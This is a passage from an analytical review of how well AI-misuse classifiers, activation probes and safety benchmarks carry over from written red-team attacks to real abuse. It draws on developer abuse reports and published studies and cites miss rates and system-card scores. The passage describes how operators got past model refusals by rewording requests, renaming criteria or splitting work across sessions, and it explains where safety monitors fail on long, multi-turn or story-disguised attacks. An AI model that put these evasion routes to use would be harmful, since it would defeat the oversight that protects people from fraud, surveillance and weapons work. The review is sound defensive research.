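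Well-resourced state organisations sometimes write quite openly about their aims when they use AI. A Chinese state security bureau wrote a manual for using AI in its work, which included a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. A user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. Anthropic's argument that overt malicious intent often marks an unsophisticated actor is therefore less convincing for state surveillance. Anthropic made that argument about biology, where it may hold because an expert can present almost any project as legitimate research.

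Intent often appears outside the request that advances the harm. A Russian procurement manager had Claude find suppliers and draft requests for quotes, and Anthropic calls each of these requests "individually mundane". But he also had it write briefings to his director that explicitly described evading European trade controls. A classifier that scores single messages could flag the briefings and pass all the purchasing work. Its recall on a message-level test would be poor, but one flagged briefing could be enough to expose the account.

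Safeguards can also lead malicious users to make their requests sound more innocent. Claude refused about nine in ten of the openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of surveillance malware, but it was less consistent when he divided the work into small web-development tasks across later sessions. After refusals, the operator of an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same capability. In the Central African Republic, Claude objected to the political criteria in a system for scoring a radio station's staff, so the operator gave the criteria neutral names and continued.

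A mundane request is therefore sometimes a reworded version of an earlier explicit one. A benchmark that contains only the explicit requests overstates how easy these users are to catch after they reword, while one with only the mundane requests omits the earlier attempt that would have revealed their intent.

### How the balance varies

Anthropic's and OpenAI's case studies don't include counts of openly malicious and ordinary requests across an entire harm area, so any ranking of the areas is a judgement based on individual cases.

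Cyber operations seem to leave the most explicit evidence. Malware, stolen credentials and commands sent to a victim's computers are recognisable from their technical content, even if the user doesn't state a motive. The exception is dual-use requests from authorised testers, which are hard to distinguish from misuse.

Fraud is not explicit in the records when the model only plays a character or translates small talk. It becomes explicit once the scammers ask for forged documents or discuss how much money to take from a victim. The Cambodian group did both kinds of work through the same network of accounts.

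Influence operations often ask for text that would be unremarkable if an honest person wrote it. A Kenyan operator requested batches of exactly 50 posts praising a minister, made to look like spontaneous public opinion, and used the same template word for word to promote shops. The political and commercial batches were equally deceptive in form, so a classifier would need a policy on fake grassroots marketing to treat them differently. Other operations stated their aims in writing. In hundreds of sessions, one that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates reused a file that called for dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide.

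Requests to profile dissidents tend to reveal their purpose, and Claude refused some of them, but requests to build surveillance software can look like ordinary development. Claude refused two Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, while the safeguards let through many requests for surveillance tools. In Mali, a single subscriber used Claude to do most of the engineering for a system designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards.

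Weapons developers often concealed the purpose of their work. A group in northern Yemen hid what its guidance software was for and split the project across sessions so that no single session revealed all of it. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The subject was clear in another case, where a user in China had Claude draft and redraft a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system. A Russian team building an armed drone swarm had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

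In illicit distillation, a company collects a rival model's answers in bulk without authorisation and trains its own model on them. This is even harder to recognise from content. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, many of them on programming tasks that any customer might set. The campaign differed from normal use in its scale, its fake accounts and its repeated use of a prompt to extract the model's reasoning.

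One such campaign also produced traffic much like a red-team data set. Before a larger attack, a laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning, and then reused the few that worked. Real attackers sometimes test a developer's defences systematically, so red-team queries can closely resemble that part of their activity.

### Written attacks and observed abuse compared

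A standard benchmark can also miss that real operators frequently write in one language and ask for output in another. Test writers often translate a whole request, so the prompt and the expected answer are in the same language. The Chinese groups in OpenAI's June report wrote in Simplified Chinese and often asked for English. Russian-speaking users in another operation asked for comments in Argentinian Spanish. In the campaign described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the users asked for social media posts mostly in English, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The campaign had listed some of the Council's experts as affiliates without their knowledge.

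What counts as one case varies even more. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 accounts, and Alibaba's campaign used thousands. Conversely, one reseller account in the biology cases served more than a dozen unrelated customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes operations that appeared to use several companies' models, so each developer has records of only part of the activity.

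The table compares the main kinds of written attack with the published cases. The right-hand column covers what developers found and chose to publish, so its mix of harms is not an estimate of how common each harm is.

| | Written attacks | Observed abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Stated intent | Standard lists usually name the harm. Jailbreak templates and red-teamers often disguise it. | Some users state it openly and others never do. It may appear only in a file name, a standing instruction or an internal report. |
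| Length | Mostly short requests, with longer role-play templates and some supporting texts. | From a message to translate to a proposal of over 200 pages. Operations last from about an hour to more than a year. |
| Number of turns | One in most benchmarks, and many in some paid red-teaming. | Thousands of messages in the influenza case, and about 2.36 million in two weeks of the dating scam. |
| Language | Mostly English, sometimes with translated copies. | Many languages, often with prompts in one and output in another. |
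| Tool use | Most benchmarks ask for text alone. | Common in cyber misuse: Guru and colleagues found Claude Code in 80% of accounts. Many scams and influence operations need only text. |
| Harm mix | Authors set quotas for each category or choose a few severe questions. | Attackers' aims determine it, but detection and publication decide which part becomes visible. |
| Unit of analysis | A prompt, a conversation, or an attempt at a fixed set of questions. | An account or an operation, which may involve one account or thousands. |

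## Do classifiers keep their accuracy on data of a different origin?

Classifiers usually lose accuracy on data of a different origin, but the loss ranges from almost nothing to most of their recall. Researchers measure this by building a classifier, or setting its threshold, on one kind of data and testing it on another. The test data they treat as real may be toxic messages from ordinary chatbot users, publicly reported chatbot failures, or attacks by human red-teamers. None of these experiments compares a classifier's recall on users whom a developer has confirmed as malicious with its recall on attacks written for testing. Apart from what developers report about their own systems, the evidence on that comparison is indirect.

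### Moderation classifiers on real traffic

Some of the earliest evidence comes from content moderation. OpenAI built a classifier for sexual, hateful, violent and harassing text and for text that depicts or supports self-harm. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained three versions and tested each on messages from OpenAI's service. They trained the first on about 90,000 public examples from academic data sets and web pages, the second on those plus 69,000 synthetic examples, and the third on both sets plus 60,000 labelled samples of production traffic.

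The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises a classifier's precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing gives a score roughly equal to the share of positive examples in the test.

| Category | Public data | Public and synthetic | Public, synthetic and production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
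| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |

The third version had the most training data, which could account for some of its lead. But the production batch was smaller than the synthetic one and helped more in every category. The difference was largest for self-harm, though that is not the fairest comparison because the team had designed much of the synthetic data to correct errors on hateful content. Even for hate, the production samples added more than the synthetic examples (0.292 versus 0.134).

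Markov and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to differences in form. Production messages were usually much longer and contained worked examples that showed the model what to do, while many public examples were short texts from Twitter or Wikipedia. The classifier had also learned accidental cues. OpenAI's red-teamers found that it gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" sign, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets.

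Real traffic helped even without labels. In a method called domain adversarial training, a second small network, the critic, tries to tell public text from production text by looking at the classifier's internal representation. The classifier learns to minimise

loss = classification error + λ · | mean critic score on public text − mean critic score on production text |

while the critic learns to make the difference as large as possible. The result should be a representation that keeps what is useful for spotting harm and drops what only identifies the source. With labels for public data alone, this raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. Once the team had labelled production samples, the method added almost nothing for self-harm and slightly lowered the score for hate.

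Labelled real examples are hard to collect because harmful messages are rare. Only 0.04% of the prompts OpenAI sampled involved self-harm. OpenAI therefore had its current classifier score a large random batch of traffic, then sent annotators some messages with high scores, some near the decision boundary and some chosen at random. About 40% of the messages selected this way were undesired, compared with 3.4% in a purely random selection. Harmful messages that the classifier confidently scores as harmless can enter such a collection only through the random part, so the collection will contain few of them.

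These labels mark undesired content, which is different from malicious use. Someone describing their own self-harm is not an attacker, and a scammer's request to translate a polite message contains nothing this classifier was built to flag.

A study of public chatbot conversations found a similar result a year later. For *TOXICCHAT*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 opening messages that people had typed into a demonstration of Vicuna, an open chatbot, over two weeks in spring 2023. About 7% were toxic, and just under 2% were jailbreak attempts. OpenAI's moderation service caught 11.7% of the toxic messages, and Perspective, a Google-affiliated tool for online comments, caught 2.7%. Most of the messages they flagged were toxic (84% for OpenAI's service and 91% for Perspective).

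The thresholds account for part of this low recall. Lin and colleagues used the thresholds that the providers recommended, and found that messages with higher scores were generally more likely to be toxic. A lower threshold would have caught more toxic messages, but the researchers found no threshold that separated them well from harmless ones.

To isolate the effect of the training data, the team trained the same small language model on different data sets and tested each version on one half of ToxicChat. The model trained on six older toxicity data sets had 37.2% recall and 50.2% precision, while the model trained on the other half of ToxicChat had 68.7% recall and 75.9% precision. The gap in recall was much wider for jailbreak attempts, at 5.1% with the older data sets and 83.5% with ToxicChat.

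ToxicChat's training and test halves came from the same demo in the same two weeks, so the higher figures show the benefit of closely matched data and do not establish that the classifier would do as well on another service. The users had also chosen to try an experimental chatbot, and some may have sent toxic messages to see what it would say. Although the messages came from real users, few are likely to resemble the fraud and espionage in developers' abuse records.

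Tests on publicly reported failures give some idea of how newer detectors compare. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and found 68 that preserved enough of the conversation to use. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 8 of the 68, Perspective flagged 7, and GPT-4o, prompted with a list of hazards to look for, flagged 61. GPT-4o also flagged 5 of 68 rewritten conversations in which the chatbot behaved properly.

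This is weak evidence about misuse, because intentional abuse caused 15% of the incidents, or about ten. Most of the others were failures of the chatbot itself, such as inventing facts, which moderation services are not designed to detect. GPT-4o also had the advantage of a hazard list that the researchers derived from the same incidents. Le Jeune and colleagues advise against using the collection as a quantitative benchmark.

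### Learning the data set instead of the attack

A classifier can score well on a mixed benchmark by recognising which data set a prompt came from. Suppose every malicious training prompt comes from a jailbreak collection and every benign one from an archive of office emails. A classifier that has learned only to recognise emails will appear highly accurate if the test prompts come from the same two sources.

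Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much the origin of the data matters. Fomin combined 18 public data sets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, ordinary questions and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Fomin trained a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and evaluated it in two ways. Conventional cross-validation splits every data set between training and testing. The stricter method, leave-one-dataset-out, trains on all the data sets except one and tests on that one. Two of the 18 used the same password-guarding prompts, so Fomin merged them and ran 17 leave-one-dataset-out tests.

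The study compares the methods by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe's AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 when the tested data set was excluded from its training. Across four open models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

Recall at a fixed threshold varied widely between held-out sets, despite the AUC of 0.912. The probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, although both are lists of explicit harmful requests. Reading the activations at a slightly later token raised the HarmBench figure to about 65%. On a benchmark of prompt injections against AI agents, the Llama probe caught 98.9%, while the same kind of probe on a small Qwen model caught none. The false positive rate ranged from 0.4% on a set of general questions to 17.4% on emails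 from the energy company Enron.

Eleven of the 17 data sets are either entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a classifier can label their prompts correctly just by recognising the data set. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify a prompt's data set, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Accuracy still dropped by 12.5 points on five data sets that mix malicious and benign prompts, so single-label sets don't fully explain the drop.

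Fomin also looked for the features responsible. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that re-expresses a model's activations as a large number of rarely active features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. For each feature, the study compared the weight *w* in the full classifier with the weight *w*₋ᵢ after removing data set *i* from training:

retention = minimum over *i* of ( *w*₋ᵢ / *w* )

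A feature that tracks attacks in general should keep its weight whichever data set is left out, while one that depends on a particular data set will lose weight or even change sign when that set is missing. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is 0.5 or less, and 14 of the 50 most influential features (28%) met that criterion. Stricter and looser cut-offs give shares from 14% to 56%.

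Deleting all 14 of these shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because the other features carry much of the same information. Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the loss of accuracy. In another test, Fomin removed the 16 directions in activation space that best identified the data sets. Accuracy on held-out data fell by 1.75 points on average, compared with 0.02 points after removing random directions, but it rose by 21 points on one data set and fell by 34 on another. Some of the information that identifies a data set therefore seems to identify attacks too.

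That overlap would explain why the usual remedies failed. Fomin tried seven, including adversarial training and reweighting the data, and the best improved accuracy by 0.7 points. Markov and colleagues had gained much more from adversarial training, but they trained their classifier with unlabelled text from the service it would be tested on, while Fomin trained the probe without any examples from the held-out set.

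Commercial and open-source detectors had uneven results on the same collection. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks. ProtectAI's prompt-injection detector caught none of the harmful requests. When a large language model was prompted to detect injections hidden in outside material, its recall ranged from 11% to 93% depending on the wording of the prompt. The wording with the highest recall also produced far more false alarms.

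All the malicious data came from published collections rather than a developer's abuse records, so the study measures transfer between sets of written or staged attacks. Fomin notes that the held-out results could overstate or understate performance on production traffic. But two benchmarks of explicit requests are probably more similar to each other than either is to a month-long fraud operation. If recall can fall from 91% to 43% between those two benchmarks, a high score on one written set is weak evidence that a classifier will do well on real abuse.

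A classifier's accuracy can also vary with the origin of records within a single test set. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audited a detector of attacks on this protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to outside tools. The detector caught 99.88% of malicious records classed as synthetic, 97.01% of those classed as transformed and 86.20% of those classed as original. It also wrongly flagged 19.9% of original benign records, but only 3.2% of benign records the developers had placed in a standard wrapper.

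The detector's overall recall was 94.77%, but this figure depends on how many records of each class the corpus contains. On 1,255 distinct texts with no wrappers or duplicates, recall was 85.84% and the false positive rate was 21.13%. According to the audit, these are the best available estimates of performance on independently collected material, although even these texts were available to the developers while they built the detector.

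### The Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues at Google tested probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model. The probes are meant to detect requests whose answers would help with a cyberattack. Every test set differed in some way from the training data, so the study covers more kinds of transfer than most.

Two of the four benign sets draw on real user traffic. The short ordinary prompts include random coding requests from a Google service other than the one that supplied the training traffic. The long ordinary prompts are real coding requests surrounded by public code, and they average more than 900,000 tokens. Cybersecurity experts curated the third set, which contains harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as how hackers breached the credit agency Equifax in 2017. The fourth set consists of synthetic conversations about security that never turn malicious.

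The five attack sets are all written attacks:

- Cybersecurity experts curated and labelled the short attacks.
- A language model generated the multi-turn attacks, which begin with harmless or ambiguous questions and become openly malicious.
- The long-context attacks are short harmful requests that the team inserted before, after or between large bodies of code.
- The known jailbreaks apply published disguises to the short attacks, which turns about 900 requests into about 17,000 prompts.
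- For automated red-teaming, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each short attack as part of a story. A second automated check kept only those that still drew a harmful answer.

The table shows the share of each set that each of four classifiers missed. The selected probe is the design that Kramár and colleagues chose for further study. The mean probe and the attention probe are earlier designs, and the last column is for Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a prompted classifier.

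| Attack set | Selected probe | Attention probe | Mean probe | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | 8.58% | 9.98% | 13.69% | 8.58% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 26.25% | 35.91% | 63.32% | 13.51% |
| Long-context attacks | 3.03% | 87.88% | 99.13% | 6.06% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.41% | 2.40% | 70.48% | 8.74% |
| Automated red-teaming | 42.46% | 43.39% | 47.56% | 20.65% |

The selected probe's miss rate on the hardest set is almost 18 times its rate on the easiest, so a single recall figure would depend mainly on how many prompts of each kind the tester included.

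The two hardest sets were probably hard for different reasons. The training data contained 1,928 short attacks but only 41 multi-turn ones, so the probe had little chance to learn how a conversation escalates. The prompted model, which did not depend on those examples, missed about half as many multi-turn attacks. For the automated red-teaming set, Gemini had rewritten plain short attacks as stories containing the harmful content, and all four classifiers did worse on the stories than on the originals. A single rewrite was enough to produce this effect, and a method that revised each attack repeatedly in response to feedback worked no better.

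Surprisingly, the selected probe missed fewer requests when they were disguised with a known jailbreak. Its training data contained no jailbreaks, so it cannot have memorised the templates. The jailbreak may add text that looks suspicious. Mariaccia and colleagues found an extreme case of this in LLM Guard, which caught most disguised prompts and almost no plain ones. Such classifiers can score better on a test of old jailbreaks than on a test of direct requests.

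The false-alarm rate also depended on the origin of the data. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts, 6.7% of the experts' harmless security questions and 11.5% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The rate on general traffic is therefore a poor predictor of how often the probe would interrupt someone who works in security.

Some differences in the table are less certain than they look. Kramár and colleagues report wide margins of error and found no statistically significant difference between their selected probe and the other leading designs. The difference on long prompts is far too large to be explained by these margins.

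### Why long prompts defeated earlier probes

The mean probe averages over all tokens. A harmful request of 50 tokens makes up half of a 100-token message but only one part in 18,000 of a 900,000-token prompt, where it barely changes the average. The probe missed 99.13% of the long-context attacks.

An attention probe is meant to avoid this by giving more weight to the tokens that matter. It gives token *j* an attention score *a*ⱼ and a value *v*ⱼ, and computes a weighted average:

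score = Σ exp(*a*ⱼ) *v*ⱼ / Σ exp(*a*ⱼ)

Every token in the denominator has some weight, however small. Suppose the attention score of one harmful token is 8 higher than that of every other token, which makes its weight about 3,000 times as large. In a 1,000-token prompt, it would receive about 75% of the total weight. In a 900,000-token prompt, it would receive about 0.3%, because the tiny weights of all the other tokens add up. The attention probe had learned its weights on short prompts, and it missed 87.88% of the long-context attacks while flagging none of the long ordinary prompts. (The paper's text attributes the problem to false alarms, but its results show missed attacks.)

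Taking the highest score instead of an average prevents this dilution, since harmless tokens cannot lower a maximum. But a harmless token can score high by chance, and this is more likely to happen in a longer prompt. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, independently of the rest, a 100-token message would cause a false alarm about 0.01% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt about 59% of the time. Two of the probes that took the maximum over single tokens flagged 44% and 82% of the long ordinary prompts.

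The selected probe combines the two ideas by computing an attention-weighted average within each run of ten consecutive tokens and taking the highest. Averaging makes a single stray token less likely to trigger the probe, and the short runs prevent distant text from diluting a harmful passage. Although it was trained only on short prompts, the probe missed 3.03% of the long-context attacks and flagged 1.23% of the long ordinary prompts. An attention probe trained on long prompts missed 1.34% of the attacks, but training it took 22 times the resources.

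To test on new requests, Kramár and colleagues excluded 1,711 of their 2,147 long-context attacks because the underlying request also appeared in the training data. Each of the remaining 436 still contains one complete harmful request at one place in a large amount of unrelated code, a structure that real misuse may lack. Ten-token windows suit that structure, but they would be less useful against an operator whose individual steps all look like ordinary programming, because no short passage would stand out.

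The long-context results are therefore only partly encouraging. The earlier probes failed because of how they combined scores, and the researchers could fix that once they tested for it. If they had tested only short prompts, they would have measured a miss rate of about 10% for the attention probe and not found the problem.

### From synthetic conversations to human red-teaming

A classifier can also keep much of its ability to rank conversations by risk while its threshold stops working. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) presents a detector for conversations that become harmful gradually, with no single message that looks dangerous. At every turn it measures how far the topic has moved, how much sensitive information has accumulated and whether the model is refusing less often. A small neural network turns these measurements into a risk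 score.

The team trained the network on synthetic eight-turn conversations. Each harmful type had harmless counterparts of the same length on matching topics, so the network could not tell them apart by counting turns. They then set the threshold so that the detector caught 90% of the harmful conversations in a separate synthetic set.

The transfer test used 750 harmful conversations from CoSafe, an earlier collection that the paper describes as human red-team work, and 222 harmless conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users had shared. Only the harmless conversations therefore came from real use. All the conversations had three user turns.

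At its preset threshold, which was chosen for synthetic data, the detector caught 20.7% of the attacks and flagged 1.8% of the harmless chats. Its AUC was 0.919, which means it usually scored an attack above a harmless chat, but most of the attacks still scored below the threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to catch 90% of the attacks would have raised the false positive rate to 16.2%. To choose a better threshold, an operator would have needed examples of the new attacks.

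Even the AUC may overstate how well the detector works, for the reason shown in Fomin's study. All the attacks come from one collection and all the harmless chats from another, so anything that distinguishes the two collections also separates attacks from harmless chats. Mishra and colleagues also tested a simple weighted sum of the same three measurements. Its AUC was 0.063, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the sum almost always gave the harmless chats the higher score. The researchers attribute the same pattern in a closely related test to ordinary users changing the subject more than the attackers did. Reversing the sum would give an AUC of 0.937, slightly better than the trained detector's, even though the reversed rule would in effect treat staying on topic as a sign of danger and so be useless in practice.

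Tests within the synthetic data also show how much the detector depended on the particular attacks in its training data. When the team had a language model paraphrase the templates behind the conversations, the detector's AUC fell from 0.993 to 0.829, even though it had trained on other paraphrased examples. The researchers then left out one type of attack at a time during training and tested the detector on the missing type. The AUC was 0.161 for attacks that split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, and 0.076 for attempts to assemble a profile from individually harmless facts. For both types, the detector tended to score harmless conversations as more dangerous than the attacks. It did transfer to a third type, in which the user gradually wears down the model's refusals, and reached an AUC of 0.914. A variant designed to ignore differences between attack types kept its overall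 score under paraphrasing, but did no better on types left out of its training.

Mishra and colleagues also ran two existing safety classifiers on both sets without further training. On the synthetic conversations, the two performed almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.996 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.992 for Qwen3Guard. On the human set, Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695, while Qwen3Guard scored 0.997. Someone choosing between them from the synthetic results would have had no reason to prefer Qwen3Guard.

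Qwen3Guard's result supports only a claim about how well it ranks conversations. The paper also lists a false positive rate of 100% for it at 90% recall, which cannot be right if the AUC is 0.997. With an AUC that high, some threshold must catch 90% of the attacks with a false positive rate below 10%. The researchers probably set the threshold incorrectly, so the result doesn't show how many of the 750 attacks Qwen3Guard would have caught at the threshold an operator would use.

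## What do developers report when they test on both written and real conversations?

OpenAI has published several tests that use both written attacks and conversations from its own service. When one model is much weaker than the rest, it usually does worst on both kinds of data. But the failure rates differ between the two, and neither kind is consistently harder. Most of the scores measure how safely the model answers, not how well a classifier detects misuse.

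### Jailbreaks from four sources

In its system card for o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, OpenAI (2024) reports testing four models on jailbreaks from four sources: ChatGPT traffic, human red-teamers, publicly known jailbreaks applied to requests from OpenAI's standard safety test, and the academic benchmark StrongReject.

For the first three sets, the score is the share of responses that an automated grader did not judge unsafe. For StrongReject, OpenAI counted only the most effective 10% of jailbreak techniques for each prompt, so those scores are much lower and can't be compared with the others.

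| Source of the jailbreaks | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT traffic | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Human red-teamers | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Known jailbreaks applied to standard requests | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| StrongReject | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

The rankings don't conflict. The four models rank in the same order on human red-teaming and StrongReject, with o1-preview first and GPT-4o last. GPT-4o also ranks last on the production set, but the other three are indistinguishable there. All four are indistinguishable on the known jailbreaks, so a developer with only that set would have had no sign that GPT-4o was weaker.

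The failure rates differ much more. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 3% of the production jailbreaks and 14% of those written by red-teamers. Perhaps red-teamers keep revising an attack until it works, while many ordinary users paste in one that no longer works. But OpenAI could include only the production jailbreaks it had identified, and it may already have trained its models to resist them. Either would make real jailbreaks look easier to resist than they are.

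OpenAI also tested the models on WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. For each harm category it took the 200 conversations whose last user message scored highest on its moderation classifier. o1 did better than o1-mini on these conversations (0.979 against 0.957) but slightly worse on OpenAI's own set of difficult requests (0.92 against 0.932). About three quarters of the gap on WildChat came from two categories of violent content, so a different mix of categories could have put o1-mini ahead.

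These WildChat conversations come from real users, but they cannot be used to measure the moderation classifier's recall, because that classifier selected them.

### Why a model's score is not a classifier's recall

A jailbreak score covers only the first of two defences. If the model handles a share *s* of attacks safely, and a classifier catches a share *r* of the harmful answers that remain, then

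share of attacks that succeed = (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*)

The o1 results include *s* but not *r*. If a classifier caught 90% of GPT-4o's harmful answers on both sets, 1.4% of the red-teamers' jailbreaks and 0.3% of the production jailbreaks would succeed. If it caught only 50% of the harmful answers to production jailbreaks, 1.5% of those jailbreaks would succeed, about the same as the red-teamers' rate.

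The value of *s* also cannot substitute for *r*. A harmless reply counts as a success even if the model never identified the request as malicious, and a classifier may fail on quite different requests from those the model fails on.

### Blocking harmful images

One of OpenAI's tests, reported in *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), comes closer to measuring a misuse classifier. It covers the image generator that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in March 2025. The chat model can refuse to start the generator. If it goes ahead, classifiers can block the prompt, and other classifiers and a reasoning model can block the finished image. OpenAI reported results for the two blocking stages alone and with the chat model's refusals added.

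OpenAI used three sources of prompts. Vetted outside red-teamers produced thousands of conversations, which it turned into an automated test. A model generated thousands more from the written policies. The third source was a set of text prompts "reflecting real-world scenarios", spread across safety categories to resemble production use. The description doesn't make clear whether users typed these prompts.

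The table converts OpenAI's scores into error rates.

| Source of the prompts | Unsafe output, blocking only | Unsafe output, with refusals | Permitted requests refused, blocking only | Permitted requests refused, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teamers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Automated red-teaming | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

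OpenAI called the automated results similar to the human ones and said this gave it additional confidence that its policies worked consistently across a range of conversations. That comparison left out the real-world prompts, on which the blocking stages let through 1.6 times as much unsafe output as on the human red-team set and 2.3 times as much as on the automated one. Similar results on two sets of written attacks can therefore both understate the failure rate on other kinds of data.

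The chat model's refusals transferred even less well. They removed 36% of the remaining unsafe output on the human red-team set, 19% on the automated set and only 4% on the real-world set. The chat model apparently recognised harmful requests far more often in the red-team sets than in the real-world set.

On the real-world set, the system let through more harmful requests and refused fewer permitted ones. This would happen if realistic prompts, both harmful and permitted, look more innocent than a red-teamer's. Mishra and colleagues' conversation detector had a similar problem when a threshold chosen on synthetic data was too high for human-written attacks. But the mix of harm categories may also have differed between the image sets, and the overall figures are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

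The 7.1% is not a miss rate either, because some of the prompts might have produced an acceptable image even without blocking. If half the prompts in each set would have produced a forbidden image without blocking, the blocking stages stopped 91% of forbidden images on the human red-team set and about 86% on the real-world set. If only 20% of the real-world prompts would have done so, the stages stopped about 65% on that set. A developer could measure the actual share by also running the test with blocking switched off.

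### Production Benchmarks

By August 2025, OpenAI's recent models scored so close to perfect on its standard test of forbidden requests that the test could no longer show differences between them or further progress. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the test as relatively saturated. OpenAI planned to replace it with Production Benchmarks, a set of multi-turn conversations modelled on production data and designed to be harder. It had introduced these benchmarks with ChatGPT agent, its web-browsing product.

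OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published two days before the GPT-5 card, gives the same four models' results on both tests. Three categories have matching names in the two tests. Each cell shows the standard score followed by the Production Benchmarks score.

| Category | GPT-4o | o4-mini | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 0.983 → 0.573 | 0.991 → 0.658 | 1.000 → 0.692 | 0.983 → 0.656 |
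| Violent wrongdoing | 1.000 → 0.633 | 1.000 → 0.845 | 1.000 → 0.817 | 1.000 → 0.744 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 1.000 → 0.939 | 0.990 → 0.862 | 1.000 → 0.967 | 0.971 → 0.866 |

The scores fell furthest for wrongdoing, the category closest to the fraud and hacking in abuse reports. All four models scored perfectly on violent wrongdoing in the standard test, but their scores differed by up to 21 points in the new one.

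Besides being real, the new conversations are longer and less direct, and OpenAI selected them for difficulty, so the whole drop should not be attributed to the use of real data. OpenAI later explained that it had built the set around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses.

Selecting failures in this way automatically lowers older models' scores. If two equally good models each fail on a random 10% of conversations, then on a test made entirely of the first model's failures, the first model would score 0 and the second about 0.9. Some of newer models' apparent progress on Production Benchmarks could therefore come from how OpenAI chose the examples.

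The same thing happens with written attacks. One jailbreak test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) consists of prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. Two of those earlier models refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI says is to be expected. To check that Astra's advantage was not limited to familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that had supplied no training data.

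### Following the scores from GPT-4o to GPT-6

Scores for nonviolent wrongdoing have risen well above GPT-4o's 0.573. OpenAI reported 0.720 for the August 2025 version of GPT-5's faster chat model and 0.800 for the October version. For GPT-5.1, OpenAI reported 0.853 for the chat model and 0.860 for the slower reasoning model. By March 2026, the reasoning models had reached 0.923 with GPT-5.2 and 1.000 with GPT-5.4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

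Scores from different cards are not directly comparable. GPT-5.1's reasoning model scored 0.930 for violence in its own card and 0.855 in the GPT-5.4 card. That 7.5-point difference is about as large as the 7.8-point drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 within the later card. A reader who combined figures from different cards could easily mistake a change in the test for a change in the model. The model may also have changed, because OpenAI retests the latest version of each older model.

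For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replaced the metric with a "safe completion rate", which covers the model's actions as well as its text. OpenAI warns against comparing the results with those in earlier cards. Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the card's safety evaluations. OpenAI ran the benchmarks without its system-level safeguards, so the results don't measure the classifiers that would run alongside the deployed model.

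OpenAI's jailbreak tests, by contrast, moved away from production data. The o1 system card included a set of jailbreaks from ChatGPT traffic, but for GPT-5 OpenAI reported only a test based on StrongReject. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced that test with multi-turn attacks derived from red-teaming. These attacks are more demanding because they adapt to the model's replies, but readers can't use the GPT-5 or GPT-5.4 scores to compare real and written jailbreaks.

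### Hard examples and ordinary traffic

A test set of production conversations chosen for difficulty cannot measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. The GPT-5.4 card also includes an estimate for representative traffic. For this estimate, OpenAI took recent conversations with GPT-5.2, had GPT-5.4 write a new final response to each, and used automated labelling to find the unsafe responses.

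The table gives unsafe responses as a percentage of the hard set and as a number per 100,000 responses in representative traffic. Each cell shows GPT-5.2 followed by GPT-5.4.

| Category | Hard set | Representative traffic, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
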